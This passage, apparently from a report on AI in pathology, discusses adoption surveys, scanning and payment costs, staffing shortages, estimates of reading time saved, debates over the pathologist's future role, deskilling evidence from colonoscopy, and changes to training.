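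Many pathologists probably first encountered AI as a chatbot. Sevim and colleagues report that pathologists widely use general-purpose chatbots for administration and teaching, though experts discourage using them for diagnosis. Wang (2026) surveyed 339 Chinese pathologists for *Chinese Pathologists’ Adoption of Large Language Models* and found that only 64 had used a language model. Those 64 rated its clinical value more cautiously than colleagues who had only heard of one. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 80% of American doctors use AI at work, mostly to write notes and summarise documents. Overall rates of AI use are therefore a poor measure of how many pathologists use it to read slides.

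### Scanners, storage and payment

Scanning adds a step to the laboratory's work and requires a great deal of storage. In *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*, Li puts a single image at 1 to 3 gigabytes. A hospital scanning a million slides a year would therefore produce 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of images annually. It would also need fast networks, colour-calibrated screens, dedicated IT staff and new hardware every three to five years.

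The scanner and the AI also have to work with the laboratory's record system. Otherwise, pathologists have to search for each image by hand and may open the wrong one. The English hospital with the clearest fall in turnaround time had built its software into that system.

American laboratories have little prospect of recovering the cost from insurers. In 2024 the College of American Pathologists backed 30 new billing codes for the extra work of digitising slides, according to Sevim and colleagues, but codes of that type only track the use of a new service and don't set a payment for it. Payments for existing work are also falling. The College's *CAP members, access new pathology leaders survey results* (2026) reports that lower reimbursement had hurt 71% of practices over two years. Of those, 26% had longer turnaround times and 18% had cut pathologist staffing. These practices have a strong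 reason to want software that saves time but little money to buy it.

### Whether software can fill the staffing gap

Britain has too few pathologists. In 2018, 12% of posts for consultant histopathologists, the senior doctors who sign out tissue reports, were vacant, and the Royal College of Pathologists (2025) believes the rate has not changed significantly. The College also estimates that about 40% of these consultants will retire within ten years. Requests to histopathology laboratories have grown by about 4.5% a year since 2007, according to the College's *The pathology workforce*.

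Histopathology received 985 applications for 104 training posts in 2025, but funding limits the number of posts. The NHS trusts that run the hospitals have to pay part of a trainee's salary. Croal (2026), writing as the College's president in *From the President*, says the specialty has lost up to 20% of its training places in recent years because trusts withdrew their share.

ASCP's *AI, Retirements, and Staffing Gaps* (2025) reports that vacancies in US laboratories have fallen since 2022 but remain above pre-pandemic levels, and that retirements have risen in 10 of 17 types of department. These figures cover laboratory staff in general, not just pathologists. Adapting to AI was the most common operational challenge among the surveyed departments.

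How much of the gap software could fill depends on more than how fast it makes people read:

working time saved = share of time spent reading × share of reading the software covers × cut in reading time

In Utrecht the cut was 39%. Suppose pathologists spend half their working time reading slides, and demand keeps growing by 4.5% a year.

| Share of reading the software covers | Working time saved | Extra cases per pathologist | Years of growth absorbed |
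|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.9 |
| 40% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 19.5% | 24.2% | 4.9 |

With 12% of posts vacant, the pathologists in post would each have to handle about 14% more cases to cover the vacancies. Software that sped up 40% of their reading would not increase their capacity that much, even if demand grew no further. The Royal College of Pathologists (2025), in its submission on NHS productivity, similarly calls automation, digital pathology and AI "only partial mitigation".

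Some pathologists expect much larger savings. Angelo De Marzo, a prostate cancer specialist at Johns Hopkins Medicine, thinks AI could cut the time for a tray of biopsy slides from 20 minutes to a few. But a pathologist who still has to examine every slide can't read that much faster and still check the software effectively. Such large savings would probably require pathologists to leave some slides unread, which the FDA allows for some smears but not for biopsies.

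AI drafts of reports could also save writing time, but pathologists have to check them. Suppose a report takes four minutes to write, a draft takes one minute to check, and a pathologist who rejects a draft writes the report from scratch. Drafting then saves time overall if fewer than three in four drafts are unusable. If checking takes three minutes, because the pathologist compares each statement with the slide, the limit falls to one in four. In the Pathology-CoT experiment, checking was several times faster than typing, but the researchers timed short descriptions of single regions, not complete reports.

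Software that handles administrative work may relieve more of the pressure on pathologists than software that reads slides. In the Royal College of Pathologists' *Workforce census spotlight 1*, 60% of British consultants said they typically worked beyond their contracted hours. The reason they gave most often was administration related to clinical duties (19%), slightly ahead of the clinical work itself (17%). Only 31% of members answered the census, so these percentages are approximate.

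A government that expected AI to make up for a shortage of pathologists might decide to train fewer of them. That decision would be hard to reverse, because a new medical graduate needs eight to ten years to become a pathologist.

### Instrument, treatment adviser or bystander

Many leading pathologists expect to keep interpreting cases and making the final diagnosis, with AI as a better tool. Derek Welch, president of the American laboratory company PathGroup, took that view in a round table published by Bristow in September 2026. He compared AI to electronic medical records and electronic signatures, which doctors resisted at first and now take for granted. A panel in the College of American Pathologists' *AI will 'enhance, not replace' pathologists* agreed. This view describes current practice and American law well. The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because AI can suggest a diagnosis,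 which an electronic signature cannot, and its diagnosis may be better than the pathologist's.

Syed Hoda, a pathologist at NYU Langone in New York, told the same round table that working faster won't protect the profession. Hoda points to radiology, where digital images let doctors read far more scans and earn more at first, but the economics later changed. Hoda wants pathologists to become "treatment pathologists", who plan therapy alongside oncologists using tests that match patients to drugs, and is exploring the idea of a clinic where they would see patients. This is close to what Jha and Topol proposed in 2016. Hoda warns that another specialty will take the work if pathologists don't, and cites radiologists, who gained a new field by learning to perform image-guided procedures.

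David Gibbs, the Plymouth network director, expects a similar change but doesn't think AI is its main cause. Targeted drugs, each with its own tests, make the pathologist's advice more valuable whether or not software reads the slides. If Gibbs is right, more time in treatment meetings would not show that AI had freed pathologists from reading slides. They might be doing the meetings on top of their reading, which is a serious objection in a country where most consultants already work beyond their hours. Hoda's plan depends on software saving a lot of time, and on employers letting pathologists spend that time with patients instead of on more slides.

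El-Khoury and Zaatari consider a hypothetical hospital workflow without a pathologist. A doctor takes a biopsy and sends it to the laboratory, where experienced staff inspect, cut, stain and scan it. The doctor receives the images and questions an AI assistant such as PathChat in ordinary language, and the assistant drafts a report. The doctor then decides whether to start treatment or order IHC, combines the results with scans and genetic tests, and makes the final diagnosis.

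They expect this to be faster and cheaper, with less disagreement between readers. But they also object that current models can misclassify rare or ambiguous cases, that most were trained on too narrow a range of patients, and that doctors can't see how a model reached its answer. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake, or whether a doctor without pathology training could challenge one.

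Better software could resolve the objections about accuracy. The last objection is harder to resolve because the workflow still needs a human check but assigns it to someone less able to do it. An oncologist would have to notice when a biopsy needed another stain despite a confident report. Somebody would also have to advise patients whose biopsies give no definite diagnosis even with IHC, like those the PulmoFoundation researchers excluded.

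El-Khoury and Zaatari think pathologists will most likely remain central to diagnosis in the near term. They consider it increasingly likely that software will then take over routine grading and counting while pathologists supervise. They think diagnosis without pathologists is unlikely in the immediate future but increasingly plausible in the long run.

### Loss of skill

A pathologist who supervises software needs to be able to do the work without it. The best evidence that this ability might fade comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps. It measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, only in examinations done without AI.

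| Examinations without AI | Number | Adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and that the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the AI, they chose at random which examinations would use it. The fall therefore can't have come from doctors saving the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas.

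But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher rates, and took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. Chance could produce the same pattern, since a centre with an unusually high rate over three months will tend to have a lower one afterwards, with or without new equipment.

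Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI drawing their attention to polyps, and looked less carefully when it was off. The result for the patient is the same, but a habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because it left out the examinations done with AI. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) warned that a biased system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it, in answer to the imagined objection "who cares if more cancer is identified".

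*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill in its search across medicine, so there is none for pathology. The experiments by Rosbach and colleagues and by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues show only how pathologists behave while using the software. To test whether pathologists lose skill, a hospital could have them read a set of slides unaided before it introduced the software and an equally difficult set, also unaided, a year later. It could then compare their results with those of pathologists elsewhere who did not have the software.

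Pathology skills can become rare when trainees see fewer cases. England has concentrated cervical cytology in a few centres, and the Royal College of Pathologists reports that trainees now get hands-on experience only if they work near one. Among British trainees who don't intend to qualify in autopsy work, 26% give too few cases as a reason. AI wasn't involved in either example, but software that handled the simple biopsies could have the same effect.

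Le Quesne, a pathologist in Glasgow, worries that trainees whose software supplies an accurate list of possible diagnoses for every case may never learn to produce one themselves. Le Quesne doubts that their own training would have taught this skill if such software had existed, and foresees a "lucky last generation" of pathologists skilled enough to notice when the AI is wrong. But Le Quesne adds that one such generation may be enough, because the machines may no longer make mistakes by the time its members retire.

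That generation may not be working for much longer. In the British census, 47% of pathologists were 50 or over and the average intended retirement age was 63, so nearly half could have retired in about 13 years. Software may well be close to faultless on common cancers by then, but it can start making new mistakes when a laboratory buys another scanner or surgeons start operating on different patients, as happened with the Linköping lymph nodes. Developers would usually still need skilled people to diagnose the slides they test it on.

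### Changes in training

The Royal College of Pathologists wants trainees to learn how AI tools are validated, when a result is implausible and when to order another test. It also reports a concern that software will take the straightforward cases from which beginners learn what normal tissue looks like. An experienced pathologist loses little by skipping normal biopsies, but trainees need them for comparison with abnormal ones. Some British hospitals have already had a similar training problem after sending routine slides to outside companies.

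Training is also uneven. Some trainees learn on screens and others on microscopes, and either group may later work in a laboratory that uses the other method. El-Khoury and Zaatari add that the profession has not agreed which skills pathologists must keep once AI does part of the work.

The most obvious safeguard is for trainees to record a diagnosis, and ideally the features that led to it, before seeing the software's answer. The FDA prescribed the same order for Paige Prostate, but in training it also gives the trainee an immediate answer on every slide, which a busy senior pathologist can rarely provide. This takes longer, but trainees are there partly to spend time on slides. A senior pathologist would still have to review the disagreements, or the trainee would learn the software's mistakes as well.

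At Johns Hopkins Medicine, De Marzo and colleagues want trainees to master the fundamentals first and treat AI as "a tool, not a crutch". De Marzo also thinks AI could teach them things that a microscope can't. It could, for instance, find 20 verified examples of a rare cancer on request, when a trainee might otherwise wait years to see that many.

Supervisors will need a new way to judge trainees' progress. In the LitePath study, junior pathologists with software were nearly as accurate as senior ones without it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found that software also raised readers' average agreement on diagnoses from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.74. A weak trainee can therefore get good results with software, and only a test without it would show whether that trainee could catch the software's mistakes.
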